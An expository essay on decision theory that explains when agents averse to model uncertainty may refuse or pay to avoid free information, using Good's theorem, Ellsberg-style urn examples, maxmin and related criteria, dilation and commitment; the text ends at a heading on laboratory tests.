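# The value of information for agents that are averse to model uncertainty

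## Why free information normally helps, and what aversion to model uncertainty changes

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own criterion, if it receives the information before choosing. Health economists use the idea to judge which medical studies deserve funding, and designers of learning machines use it to decide how much a machine should experiment. Free information never has negative value for a textbook agent, which assigns a single probability to each possibility and maximises expected utility, the average worth of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the information is useless, the agent makes the same choice it would have made without it.

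Many agents, human and artificial, depart from the textbook account because they suspect that their probabilities may be wrong and guard against this. They face model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, which means not knowing which probabilistic model of the world is true. This differs from not knowing how a die will land when it is certainly fair. An agent that is averse to model uncertainty may pay to avoid information. It may also want information badly and still refuse every action that would produce it. Both behaviours are easier to understand once the ordinary result and its assumptions are clear.

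### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967 but claimed little originality for it. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds a form of the theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and an earlier sketch in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

Suppose an agent must pick one of several acts, and can first learn, at no cost, which of several possible answers e is the true one. Write f(a, e) for the probability of answer e multiplied by the expected utility of act a given e. Without the answer, the agent has to settle on one act for all cases, so the best it can expect is the largest total, max over a of Σₑ f(a, e). With the answer, it can pick a separate act for each case and expects Σₑ max over a of f(a, e). Now let a* be the best act for the uninformed agent. For every single answer e, the largest f(a,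 e) is at least f(a*, e), since a* is one of the acts available. Adding up over the answers gives

Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ Σₑ f(a*, e) = maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e).

Free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximizes it, because an average of maxima is never below the maximum of the averages. It strictly raises expected utility whenever some answer with positive probability would make the agent strictly prefer another act to a*, the act it would choose without the information.

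*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives a small example. The agent knows that urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white; declining the bet yields 0. An agent that does not know which urn was picked should bet, and expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. An agent that will learn the urn first can bet if it is X and decline if it is Y, and expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5.

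Information can still help when the urns are less extreme. If X holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse, the bet is worth 2.2 given X and −0.2 given Y, so the informed agent expects 1.1 and the information is worth 0.1. With seven black marbles in X and three in Y, the bet is worth 1.8 or 0.2. The agent takes it either way, so the information is worth exactly zero. Even in the first version, an agent can be unlucky and learn that the urn is Y, in which case it expects 0 instead of the 1 it expected a moment earlier. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns the expectation before the answer arrives.

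The result also follows from a simple geometrical argument. Let p be the probability of black. The best available choice is worth the larger of 0 and 4p − 1, so its graph is flat at first and then bends upward. Learning moves p up or down, but the agent's possible later values of p must average out to the present one. Because the graph only bends upward, the average of its heights at those later values is at least its height at the present p. In the first example, p moves from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the value of the best choice rises from 1 to an average of 1.5.

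### What the theorem takes for granted

Five assumptions do the work, and they are of rather different kinds.

- The agent has one prior, that is, one probability distribution that it holds before the evidence.
- It ranks acts by expected utility, and the acts have no bearing on how probable the states of the world are.
- It updates by conditioning on the evidence (Bayes' rule), and it knows in advance that it will do so and will then choose the best act by its updated beliefs.
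- The information costs nothing in money, time or anything else.
- Learning leaves the outcomes as they were.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to tell you how the detective novel you are reading ends. You may sensibly refuse, because knowing the solution makes reading the book a different and poorer experience. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello must keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it.

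Skyrms also shows that the third assumption can be loosened considerably. The agent need not become certain of any proposition, as long as it trusts its own future beliefs. For example, supposing that it will later give a claim a probability of 0.8, it gives the claim 0.8 now. The second assumption is harder to loosen. Under evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as evidence about states that the act cannot influence, the theorem fails and an agent can refuse a free look inside a box. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states the conditions more technically, as act-state independence, dynamic consistency (later choices agree with earlier plans) and well-behaved priors. It also notes that information can lower expected utility in games, where an agent's acts may change the probabilities of the states.

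Those failures are unrelated to aversion to model uncertainty. An agent with this aversion gives up the single prior, the plain averaging of expected utilities, or both, but it may satisfy everything else on the list.

### Chance and model uncertainty

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that separate chance from model uncertainty. In one version, there are two urns, each with 100 marbles. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and the second holds black and white marbles in an undisclosed proportion. A person wins a prize by correctly naming the colour of a marble drawn from an urn. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to name.

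No single prior can produce that pattern. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think black is less than 50 per cent likely in the second. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on white, they must think white is less than 50 per cent likely in the second, and the two probabilities then add up to less than 100 per cent. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) similarly shows that a prior leaning towards one colour can explain the first choice but predicts the wrong second choice when the colours' payoffs are swapped. This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones. It differs from risk aversion, a dislike of variable outcomes even when the odds are known, and an agent can have either without the other.

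A Bayesian agent puts a prior over the possible compositions of the second urn. If that prior is symmetrical, the agent gives black a probability of one half and is indifferent between the urns, so its doubt about the second urn's composition has no effect on a single bet. Under all the criteria below, that doubt has some effect.

### Criteria for a cautious agent

Let m be a model of the world, here a possible composition of the urn, and let U(a, m) be the expected utility of option a if m is true. U(a, m) already averages over chance within the model. Let b(m) be the weight the agent gives to m in its beliefs. An expected utility maximiser scores option a by Σₘ b(m) U(a, m).

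The maxmin rule replaces the single prior b with a set B of priors that the agent is unwilling to choose between. The agent scores each option a by its lowest expected utility over the set, min_{b∈B} Σₘ b(m) U(a, m), and picks the option with the highest score. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its modern foundations in 1989, and philosophers and statisticians often call it gamma-maximin. The agent's caution depends on B. If B includes, for each model, a prior that assigns it probability 1, the agent judges each option only by the model in which it does worst. An agent whose priors are all close to one another behaves almost like a Bayesian.

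Smooth ambiguity aversion uses a single b but applies an increasing concave function φ to the utility under each model, so the score is Σₘ b(m) φ(U(a, m)). Because φ is concave, a gain in a good model counts for less than an equal loss in a bad one. Applying the inverse of φ converts the score back to units of utility. The result is expected utility if φ is linear, and it approaches the worst case as φ becomes very concave.

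Under the percentile criterion, the agent picks a confidence level, say 80 per cent, and scores an option by the largest return y such that U(a, m) ≥ y holds with at least that probability under b. The score does not depend on how low U(a, m) falls in the remaining 20 per cent. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) over models does depend on this bad tail, because it is the average of U(a, m) over the worst fraction α of models, weighted by b. CVaR also equals the lowest expected utility over all beliefs b′ that give no model more than b(m)/α, so an agent that uses it is a maxmin agent with those beliefs as its set of priors.

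We can compare them using the bet that wins 3 if a marble drawn from an urn is black and loses 1 if it is white. The urn holds 100 marbles, of which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 are black, and each of these five models has a weight of one fifth. The bet's expected utility under the five models is −0.6, 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6, respectively.

| Criterion | Score of option a | Score of the bet |
|---|---|---|
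| Expected utility | Σₘ b(m) U(a, m) | 1.00 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, φ(x) = −e⁻ˣ | φ⁻¹(Σₘ b(m) φ(U(a, m))) | 0.43 |
| Percentile, 80 per cent | largest y with b(U(a, m) ≥ y) ≥ 0.8 | 0.20 |
| CVaR over models, α = 40 per cent | mean of U(a, m) in the worst 40 per cent | −0.20 |
| Maxmin, all priors over the five models | min over b in B of Σₘ b(m) U(a, m) | −0.60 |

If the agents knew that the urn held 50 black marbles, all five would score the bet at exactly 1. When they are unsure of the composition, the last two decline it. The scores depend on the settings, and a maxmin agent with a narrow set of priors could easily be more willing to bet than a smooth one with a strongly concave φ.

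Aversion to model uncertainty does not by itself give an agent a reason to refuse free information. For any criterion with this aversion, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information as the score of the best plan that may depend on the information received, minus the score of the best fixed act. If all plans are allowed, this value cannot be negative, because one of the plans is to choose the best fixed act whatever the information turns out to be.

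Information can even be unusually valuable to an agent that is averse to model uncertainty. Iskandar's example has two actions and two states, where each action yields 1 in its own state and −1 in the other. An agent with a single prior that gives the first state probability x values perfect information at 1 − |2x − 1|, which is at most 1. A maxmin agent that considers every x judges each action by its worst case, so it expects −1 without the information and 1 with it. The information is therefore worth 2 to this agent, twice the maximum under any single prior. If the agent can choose between the actions by tossing a coin, it can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 0 without the information, and the value of the information falls to 1.

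### Updating a set of priors

Under Iskandar's definition, the agent can fix its whole plan before receiving the information. Most agents will decide again afterwards, when their beliefs have changed. An agent with one prior will still favor the plan that looked best beforehand, but an agent with a set of priors may prefer a different one.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) observes that a model with imprecise probabilities requires a choice of rule for updating its set of distributions. The common choice is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set that gave the evidence a positive probability and keeps all the results. Suppose an urn of 100 marbles holds either 30 or 70 black ones, and the priors in the set give 70 a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. After one black draw, the range is about 0.37 to 0.90. After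 ten black draws in a row, with the marble put back each time, every distribution in the set gives 70 a probability above 0.999. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this as learning that reduces ambiguity to risk, in which the priors come together and taking the minimum over them stops mattering.

Some evidence, however, widens the range of probabilities for an event whatever the result. Statisticians call this dilation. An agent that foresees it may, for example, pay not to learn which urn somebody drew from.

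This stems from a conflict between two ways of taking a worst case. An agent can judge a whole plan before seeing any data, using the prior that is worst for that plan. Or it can wait for the data, update every prior, and take the worst case then. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives an example where the difference is easy to calculate. A decision maker must approve or reject a policy for one population after a study of another. The effect in the studied population is −2 or +2, with equal probability, and the effect in the target population lies within 1 of it. The decision maker also believes that the target effect is zero on average. So under each prior in the set, the average target effect is −t if the studied effect is −2 and +t if it is +2, for some t between 1 and 3. Approval therefore has an expected value of zero under every prior.

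Suppose the study reveals with certainty whether the answer is −2 or +2. If it is −2, the worst prior has t = 3, and approval looks like a loss of 3. If it is +2, the worst prior has t = 1, and approval looks like a gain of only 1. These two worst cases average −1, although every prior in the set values approval at 0. They come from different priors, and a single prior that combined them would contradict the decision maker's belief that the effect averages zero. If the study is noisier and gives the right answer with probability p, the spurious loss is 2p − 1. This loss is zero when the study is uninformative (p = 1/2) and grows as the study becomes more accurate.

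Lim also gives the conditions under which this problem disappears. The priors must agree on the probabilities of everything the data could help to settle, and whatever they disagree about must be free to vary separately from case to case. In the example, that means dropping the belief in a zero average, so that any effect from −3 to −1 in the bad case can go with any effect from 1 to 3 in the good one. The updated sets then average back to the original set, and Lim extends to these agents David Blackwell's classical theorem that a more informative experiment is never worse for the decision maker. The condition is demanding because an agent whose doubts about different cases are connected, as they are whenever one unknown quantity affects several cases, will generally not meet it.

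### Foreseeing one's own choices

An agent's choice now depends on whether it foresees that it may later abandon its plan. A naive agent assumes that it will carry out whatever plan looks best now. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices, takes them as given, and works backwards from them. Bradley and Steele illustrate the difference with Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay aboard. A naive Odysseus would try this, jump when he heard the sirens, and drown. A sophisticated Odysseus knows that he would jump, so he has himself tied to the mast.

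In a problem about information, commitment means fixing in advance what one will do after each possible answer. Iskandar's definition applies again to an agent that can do this, so free information cannot hurt it. A sophisticated agent that cannot commit has only the cruder remedy of refusing the information.

An agent with a set of priors can turn down free information even though each prior in the set obeys Good's theorem. Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the set as a committee with one member for each prior. Every member would want to learn the evidence if she alone were to make the later decision. But the committee will decide by its own rule, and a member who knows that this rule defers to the most pessimistic member may reasonably vote against hearing the evidence. She makes no mistake in predicting what the committee would do. A naive committee would hear the evidence and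 then act against the plan for which it wanted the evidence.

### Information that comes free and information that must be earned

So far the agent has received information without having to act for it. Often, though, an agent can get information only by taking an action that has other consequences. For example, a doctor learns how well a drug works by giving it to patients. In reinforcement learning, where machines learn from rewards by trial and error, taking an action partly for what it will reveal is called exploration.

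*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013, first presented in 1999) compares the expected gain from learning about an action with the expected loss from trying it. Suppose the best familiar action is worth k, and another action has an uncertain worth q whose mean is below k. Learning q helps only if q exceeds k, in which case the agent gains q − k each time it uses the action. The average of that gain over the agent's beliefs is the value of perfect information about the action. The agent should try the action when this value exceeds the expected loss, which is k minus the mean of q. This amounts to adding the value of perfect information to each action's expected worth as a bonus. The bonus is an upper limit on the gain from one step of exploration, because a single try seldom reveals q exactly.

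The urn with five possible compositions shows how differently a cautious agent can treat the two kinds of information. The familiar option is the same bet on an urn known to hold 55 black marbles, which is worth 1.2. For simplicity, we assume that a single bet on the doubtful urn reveals its composition. For an expected utility maximiser, that information is worth 0.4 per later bet, while trying the doubtful urn gives up 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. It should therefore try the doubtful urn if it has at least one more bet to come.

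Suppose the agent with smooth ambiguity aversion from the table applies φ to its total over all bets. Learning the doubtful urn's composition before a single bet would raise its score from 1.2 to 1.48, so it would pay up to 0.28 for that information. But with two bets to make, trying the doubtful urn first scores 1.67, against 2.4 for staying with the familiar one, so the agent stays with the familiar urn. Adding more bets does not change this choice. In three of the five models, trying the doubtful urn loses 1.8, 1.0 or 0.2, and no later bet recovers the loss. In the other two, the gains grow without limit as bets are added, but φ flattens out, so larger gains barely raise the score. Even with a thousand bets ahead, the agent considers one try as bad as a sure loss of about 0.69, so it avoids the doubtful urn.

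## Paying not to learn which urn was drawn

In the urn bet that illustrated Good's theorem, learning which urn the coin had picked was worth 0.5, because the agent knew what each urn held. Bradley and Steele remove that knowledge. Someone again tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns, X and Y, each holding ten marbles, and draws a marble from the chosen urn. The agent knows only that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, not how the colours are divided between the urns. As before, the bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, and declining yields 0. Before the agent decides, someone offers to tell it which urn was picked.

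Let k be the number of black marbles in X, so that Y holds 10 − k. The agent's set of priors contains one prior for each k from 0 to 10. Under every one of them the probability of black, before anyone names the urn, is

½ × k/10 + ½ × (10 − k)/10 = ½.

That probability becomes k/10 if the agent hears "X" and (10 − k)/10 if it hears "Y". Either way, the agent goes from a precise probability for black to a set of values from 0 to 1.

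A sophisticated agent that follows the maxmin rule works backwards from its later choice. If it hears "X", it scores the bet by the worst case, k = 0, in which the marble is certainly white and the bet loses 1. Declining scores 0, so the agent declines. It also declines if it hears "Y", where the worst case is k = 10. Learning the urn therefore leads to no bet and is worth 0. Without the name, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 under every prior, so the agent takes it. If staying ignorant costs δ, it is worth 1 − δ, compared with 0 for learning the urn, so the agent pays any price below 1.

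The result depends on how far the range widens. Suppose the agent also knows that each urn holds at least three black marbles. The probability of black is then at least 0.3 after either answer, so the bet is worth at least 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. The agent takes the bet either way and would pay nothing to avoid learning which urn was drawn. If each urn is guaranteed to hold only two black marbles, the bet's worst-case value is −0.2, and the agent is again willing to pay anything below 1. The amount it would pay jumps when the lowest probability of black falls below one quarter, the point at which the bet breaks even.

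### Dilation

The widening of the range is dilation, which Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied in general, asking when it occurs and which sets of priors are immune to it. An event A undergoes strict dilation if, for every answer e that the agent might receive,

lowest P(A | e) < lowest P(A) ≤ highest P(A) < highest P(A | e).

In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) call this a uniform loss of precision and point out that it conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

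The lowest probability can fall whatever the answer because the worst cases after the two answers come from different priors, as in Lim's policy example. Here the worst case is k = 0 after "X" and k = 10 after "Y". Under any single prior in the set, the probability cannot fall after both answers.

Dilation also requires the answer and the event to be related under at least some of the priors. If the agent knew that each urn held five black marbles, learning the urn's name would leave the probability of black at one half under every prior. Here the name may matter a great deal, but the agent cannot tell whether "X" makes black more or less likely.

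More evidence may narrow the range again. Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* reports that Seidenfeld and his co-authors contrasted dilation, a short-run effect, with the classical theorems about different priors coming to agree in the long run. If an agent's priors all gave every composition some minimum probability, many draws with replacement from the named urn would reveal its composition. But each prior in the example is certain of one k, so draws can eliminate only the priors that gave zero probability to what was drawn. In any case, the agent must decide on the bet now, before any more draws.

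Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld described a very similar problem in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). They also discussed cases in which a state of belief has value in itself, as when a reader does not want to know how a novel ends. In the urn bet, by contrast, the agent places no value on ignorance itself, and the prizes are the same whether or not it learns which urn was drawn.

Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004) had drawn practical advice from the same effect. A doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and learns the patient's address. Suppose the doctor knows that 1 per cent of such patients have tuberculosis but has no idea how the rate varies between two neighbourhoods. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the doctor instead updates every prior on the address, the probability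 of tuberculosis ranges from 0 to 1 for either neighbourhood. The best worst-case policy is then to choose the diagnosis by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time whatever the true rates are.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address has the lowest worst-case expected loss of all policies, including randomised ones, if the set contains every joint distribution of address and disease that agrees with the known overall rate, and the loss depends only on the disease. Address and disease are independent in one of those distributions, and if it is the true one, no policy can gain anything from the address. When the doctor knows something about how the rates vary, the set is smaller and the advice is less clear. It then depends on the kind of adversary assumed to choose the worst case, particularly on what that adversary knows.

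Grünwald and Halpern also show that an agent with one prior can do badly, though for a different reason. Suppose that 45 per cent of the patients have tuberculosis, and the doctor adopts a uniform prior over the unknown links between address and disease because it is convenient. After the doctor sees one tuberculosis patient from a neighbourhood, the doctor's probability that the next patient from there has the disease rises to 4p/(p + 3), with p = 0.45, or about 0.52, so the doctor switches the diagnosis to tuberculosis. If address has no bearing on the disease, the error rate rises from 45 to 55 per cent. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns the gain expected under the agent's own prior. Grünwald and Halpern measure the gain by the true distribution, because a prior chosen for convenience need not reflect anyone's beliefs.

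### Eleven members, one decision

The committee that Bradley and Steele use to explain such refusals has eleven members in the urn problem, each certain of a different value of k. If the member who is certain that k = 10 could decide alone, she would bet on hearing "X" and decline on hearing "Y", and would expect 1.5, compared with 1 without the name. The member with k = 0 would make the opposite choices and also expect 1.5. Members with k = 9 or 1 would expect 1.3, and those with k = 8 or 2 would expect 1.1. The other five would bet whatever they heard, so the name has no value to them. Six of the eleven would therefore pay to learn the name if they could decide alone, and none would pay to avoid learning it.

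The committee, however, follows the maxmin rule, which lets the most pessimistic member block the bet. That is the member with k = 0 after "X" and the member with k = 10 after "Y". All eleven members foresee this, so they all value learning at 0 and not learning at 1 − δ, and they vote unanimously to pay not to learn.

The committee can sensibly reject its members' unanimous view that learning does no harm, because the members have different later choices in mind. The member with k = 10 wants to hear the name so that the committee can bet on X alone, while the member with k = 0 wants it to bet on Y alone. The committee will carry out neither plan, since it will decline in both cases.

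### The independence axiom

The behaviour also occurs outside urn problems and under decision rules other than maxmin. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, traces it to the failure of the independence axiom, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to characterise expected utility. Take three options A, B and C, and an event with probability p. If an agent prefers B to A, the axiom requires it also to prefer "B if the event happens, otherwise C" to "A if the event happens, otherwise C", since C is common to both.

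Suppose an agent breaks the axiom by preferring B to A but preferring the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C. Before it chooses, it can learn whether the event has happened. If it accepts the information and the event has happened, it will choose B. If the event has not happened, it gets C. Accepting therefore amounts to taking the mixture of B and C. If it refuses, it can choose the mixture of A and C, which it prefers. So it refuses, and if that preference is strict, it will pay a small sum to avoid learning.

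The urn agent fits this pattern, where the event is that the coin picks X. Let A be betting on a marble from X, B be declining, and C be betting on a marble from Y. The agent values A at its worst case, −1, so it prefers B. The mixture of A and C is the original bet, worth 1 under every prior. The mixture of B and C is a bet that counts only if the coin picks Y, and its worst case is −0.5. The ranking reverses because every black marble missing from X is in Y, so C offsets the risk in A until the agent learns which urn the coin picked.

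Wakker also concludes, conversely, that an agent that can rank all its options and never declines free information must satisfy independence. Bradley and Steele therefore sort decision rules for sets of priors by whether they give up independence or a complete ranking of options. The maxmin rule ranks every pair of options but violates independence, so in some problems it requires the agent to pay to avoid information. Other rules leave some options unranked.

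Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, showed that Wakker's argument tacitly requires the same event to settle both mixtures. If separate dice settle them and C is the best of the three options, an agent that sees both dice can pick whichever mixture yields C. It misses C only if neither mixture yields it, which has probability p². This can make the information worth having even to an agent that violates independence. A violation therefore guarantees only that there is some possible choice in which the agent would refuse information. In the urn problem one coin settles everything, so Sobel's exception doesn't apply.

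Wakker also assumes that the agent cannot commit in advance to its later choice. The most direct remedy is to give it a way to do so.

### Fixing the plan in advance

An agent that can commit chooses between whole plans, and the urn problem has four of them, apart from randomised ones.

| Plan | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 5 | Value if k = 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
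| Bet only after "X" | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only after "Y" | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As under Iskandar's definition, the value of the information cannot be negative, because the agent can still plan to perform the best uninformed act whatever the answer. In the urn problem the value is exactly zero. "Always bet" scores 1, the same as the best choice without the name, and no randomised plan does better. Suppose the agent bets with probability s after "X" and t after "Y". If k = 5, this plan is worth ½(s + t), which is at most 1. Since k = 5 is in the set, no plan can have a worst case above 1. An agent that can commit to a plan therefore has no reason to pay either to learn the name or to avoid learning it.

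Commitment also has drawbacks. The agent needs something to hold it to the plan, because on hearing "X" it will judge the bet worse than declining. Planning also takes more work. LaValle, another of Wakker's commentators, points out that an agent that violates independence cannot replace the later branches of a decision tree with a summary value. It has to compare complete strategies for everything that may follow and affect its preferences. For one bet that means a table with four rows, but the number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of choices.

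### Changing the updating rule or the priors

Without a commitment device, an agent could try to arrange its beliefs so that it will want to carry out its plan. Marciano Siniscalchi has described what stands in the way, and Li (2015), in *Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity*, calls the point almost a folk theorem. Four attractive assumptions cannot all hold together:

- dynamic consistency, so that the agent later agrees with its earlier plan;
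- consequentialism, so that its later choice depends only on what can still happen;
- reduction, so that it does not care in what order uncertainties resolve, if the final prospects are the same;
- no restriction on the kinds of model uncertainty it may have.

The sophisticated maxmin agent gives up dynamic consistency and as a result pays not to learn which urn was drawn. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead give up consequentialism, by having the agent update in whatever way keeps its original plan optimal. If it had planned to bet on black, then on hearing "X" it could keep only the priors with k of at least 3, under which the bet is worth at least 0.2, and so go ahead. On hearing "Y", it could keep only those with k of at most 7. The agent then has no reason to avoid learning the urn's name. But an agent that had planned to bet on white at the same odds would, on hearing "X", have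 to keep the priors with k of at most 7. Two agents with the same priors and the same evidence would end up with different beliefs about urn X, only because they had planned different bets. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants beliefs to reflect what the evidence supports.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the set of priors instead. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the answers with beliefs after each answer taken from any priors in the set, even a different prior for each answer. Maxmin agents with rectangular sets are dynamically consistent when they update each prior by Bayes' rule. The urn agent's set is not rectangular, because the contents of X determine the contents of Y. To make it rectangular, the agent must add priors in which the two urns vary separately, including one in which neither holds any black marbles.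 The probability of black then ranges from 0 to 1 even before anyone names the urn. The original bet has a worst case of −1, so the agent declines it whether or not it learns which urn was drawn.

This agent would not pay to stay ignorant, but only because it has discarded its knowledge that half the marbles are black. Without that knowledge, it can no longer count on the value that ignorance would have protected, that of a bet worth 1 under every one of its original priors. Rectangularity is harmless where the agent's doubts about different cases are separate. Here it removes the aversion to information by making the agent behave as though it had less information from the start.

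### A rule that leaves options unranked

Bradley and Steele keep the priors and the updating rule but replace the maxmin rule. Their non-dominated-set rule excludes an option only if some other option has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. It does not rank the remaining options, so the agent may choose any of them. After the urn agent hears "X", the bet is worth between −1 and 3, depending on the prior, and declining is worth 0. Neither option dominates the other, so the agent may take the bet or decline it.

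This complicates the earlier decision, because the agent cannot predict what it will do after hearing the name. Bradley and Steele let the value of learning be a set of numbers, one for each combination of permitted later choices. If k = 10, the bet is worth 3 after "X" and −1 after "Y", so the possible values of learning are

½ × {0, 3} + ½ × {0, −1} = {−0.5, 0, 1, 1.5}.

If the agent pays δ not to learn which urn was drawn, the value of that option is 1 − δ. One option dominates the other only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest value under every prior. Even with k as low as 10, neither option dominates if δ is below 1.5, so the agent may either learn which urn was drawn or pay not to.

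However, the rule never requires the agent to pay, in this problem or any other of the same form. For any prior in the set, the act that is best by that prior is permitted after each answer, since nothing can dominate it. One possible value of learning is therefore what an agent who held only that prior would expect to get, and by Good's theorem this is at least the value of not learning. So not learning is never strictly better under any prior, let alone under all of them.

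Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors avoids this problem, because rules that violate independence sometimes require an agent to pay not to learn, and rules that leave options unranked sometimes permit it. They therefore weaken their original principle to say that avoiding free evidence may be permissible but should never be the only permissible choice.

The guarantee is rather weak. The maxmin agent pays at most 1 for ignorance, but under the non-dominated-set rule an agent may pay 1.4 and expect −0.4, even though it could guarantee itself 0 by learning the name and then declining. The rule permits this because an agent that learns the name might decline after "X" and bet after "Y", which is worth −0.5 if k = 10. The rule removes the obligation to pay for ignorance but gives very little guidance on whether to pay.

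### Is refusing free information irrational?

In a 2009 critical assessment of the literature on ambiguity aversion, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein count aversion to information against the whole approach. If giving up a single prior leads an agent to pay for ignorance, they take that as a reason to keep the single prior. Wakker had used the same consideration to defend independence, hoping that people would find it obvious that free information is always welcome. Kelsey was less sure, pointing out that someone may refuse a test for a gene that would kill them at around 40 simply because they do not want to live with the knowledge. Wakker replied that the knowledge probably changes how good the person's life is, so the information is not free in the relevant sense. Kelsey also thought that the principle should follow from more basic assumptions about rationality, not serve as one.

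Siniscalchi's (2011) work on dynamic choice suggests a different answer to the charge, which is that an agent may refuse information in order to hold itself to a plan. *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Li and Zhou 2015) describes this as a trade-off between the value of information for the agent's decision and the value of commitment. In the urn problem, learning the urn's name is worth 0 to an agent that can commit to its plan. Without commitment, the agent will pay up to 1 to avoid learning the name. This payment is entirely for commitment, since 1 is exactly what the agent loses by abandoning its plan to bet.

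This answer explains the refusal well, though it may not satisfy a critic. Odysseus has himself tied to the mast because the sirens' song will change what he wants, whereas the urn agent's desires stay the same and it guards only against its own way of handling evidence. Bradley and Steele remark that a sensible person who found some evidence unhelpful would ignore it rather than pay to avoid it. An agent that can ignore the name after hearing it will bet anyway and keep its money, but if it always acts on its updated priors, paying is the best it can do.

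Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that rationality can also require expected utility maximisers to reject free and relevant information when they are not certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Like agents with sets of priors, they are protecting a decision from the way they may later handle the evidence. Refusal by itself is therefore weak evidence of irrationality. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's charge applies better to the predictable change of mind that makes refusal sensible.

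### Ranking sources of information

The theorems on comparing sources of information also separate agents that can commit from agents that cannot. Blackwell called one source more informative than a second if adding noise to the first source's signals can reproduce the second's. Li and Zhou give the example of a firm that does not know whether 10 or 20 per cent of people like its new product. Asking two people is more informative than asking one, because the firm could pick one of the two answers at random and ignore the other. Blackwell's theorem states that this ranking holds exactly when every expected utility maximiser, in every decision problem, finds the first source at least as valuable as the second.

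Boğaçhan Çelen extended the theorem to maxmin agents in 2012, and Li and Zhou extended it to a much wider family that includes smooth ambiguity aversion. They assume that the agent can commit to a plan and knows the probability of each signal in each state, so that its model uncertainty concerns only the states. They also need a technical condition that stops the agent from ruling out some states. One half of the proof repeats the argument about constant plans. An agent with the better source can add the noise itself and follow any plan that uses the noisier one, so the better source is never worth less. For the other half, Li and Zhou show that if one source is not more informative than another, it is worth strictly less in some decision problem.

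That second half depends on caution. An agent that scores each plan by its best case already expects the best outcome of the best act, so it values all sources equally, and we can't tell from its choices which source is more informative. The theorem can also fail for cautious agents that do not commit to a plan. In the urn problem, such an agent pays not to hear the urn's name, although hearing it is more informative than hearing nothing. Li and Zhou show that the theorem still holds for maxmin agents whose sets of priors are rectangular with respect to both sources being compared.

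Li asks whether an agent holding a ticket that pays 1 if the marble is black would rather learn the colour straight away or hear the name of the urn first. The name cannot help the agent, because it has no decisions left to make. Li's agents are dynamically consistent but give up reduction, so the order in which they learn things may matter to them. They value a ticket by working backwards through what they will learn. For a maxmin agent, the ticket is worth 0.5 if the agent learns the colour straight away. If the agent hears the urn's name first, the ticket will be worth 0 after either "X" or "Y", so it is worth 0 now.

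Li proves that such agents are averse to partial information exactly when their preferences satisfy a condition called event complementarity. In this example, the condition requires a bet on black to be worth at least as much as a bet on "black from X" plus a bet on "black from Y". The maxmin agent values the bet on black at 0.5 and each of the other two at 0, because either urn might hold no black marbles. Ambiguity-averse maxmin agents always satisfy the condition. Agents with multiplier preferences, which penalise models according to their distance from a reference model, are indifferent to partial information. Some agents with variational preferences, a broader family, are averse to ambiguity but like partial information.

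When the agent in Li's model does have a choice to make, it always welcomes complete information. But a more detailed source of partial information may be worth less than a coarser one, and the value of partial information need not rise or fall steadily with the agent's ambiguity aversion. Li also argues that ambiguity can last indefinitely when agents have to choose whether to collect information, because they may find too little reason to do so. This calls into question a common criticism of these models, that experience in a stable environment should eventually remove the ambiguity.

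## Laboratory tests of whether people avoid information

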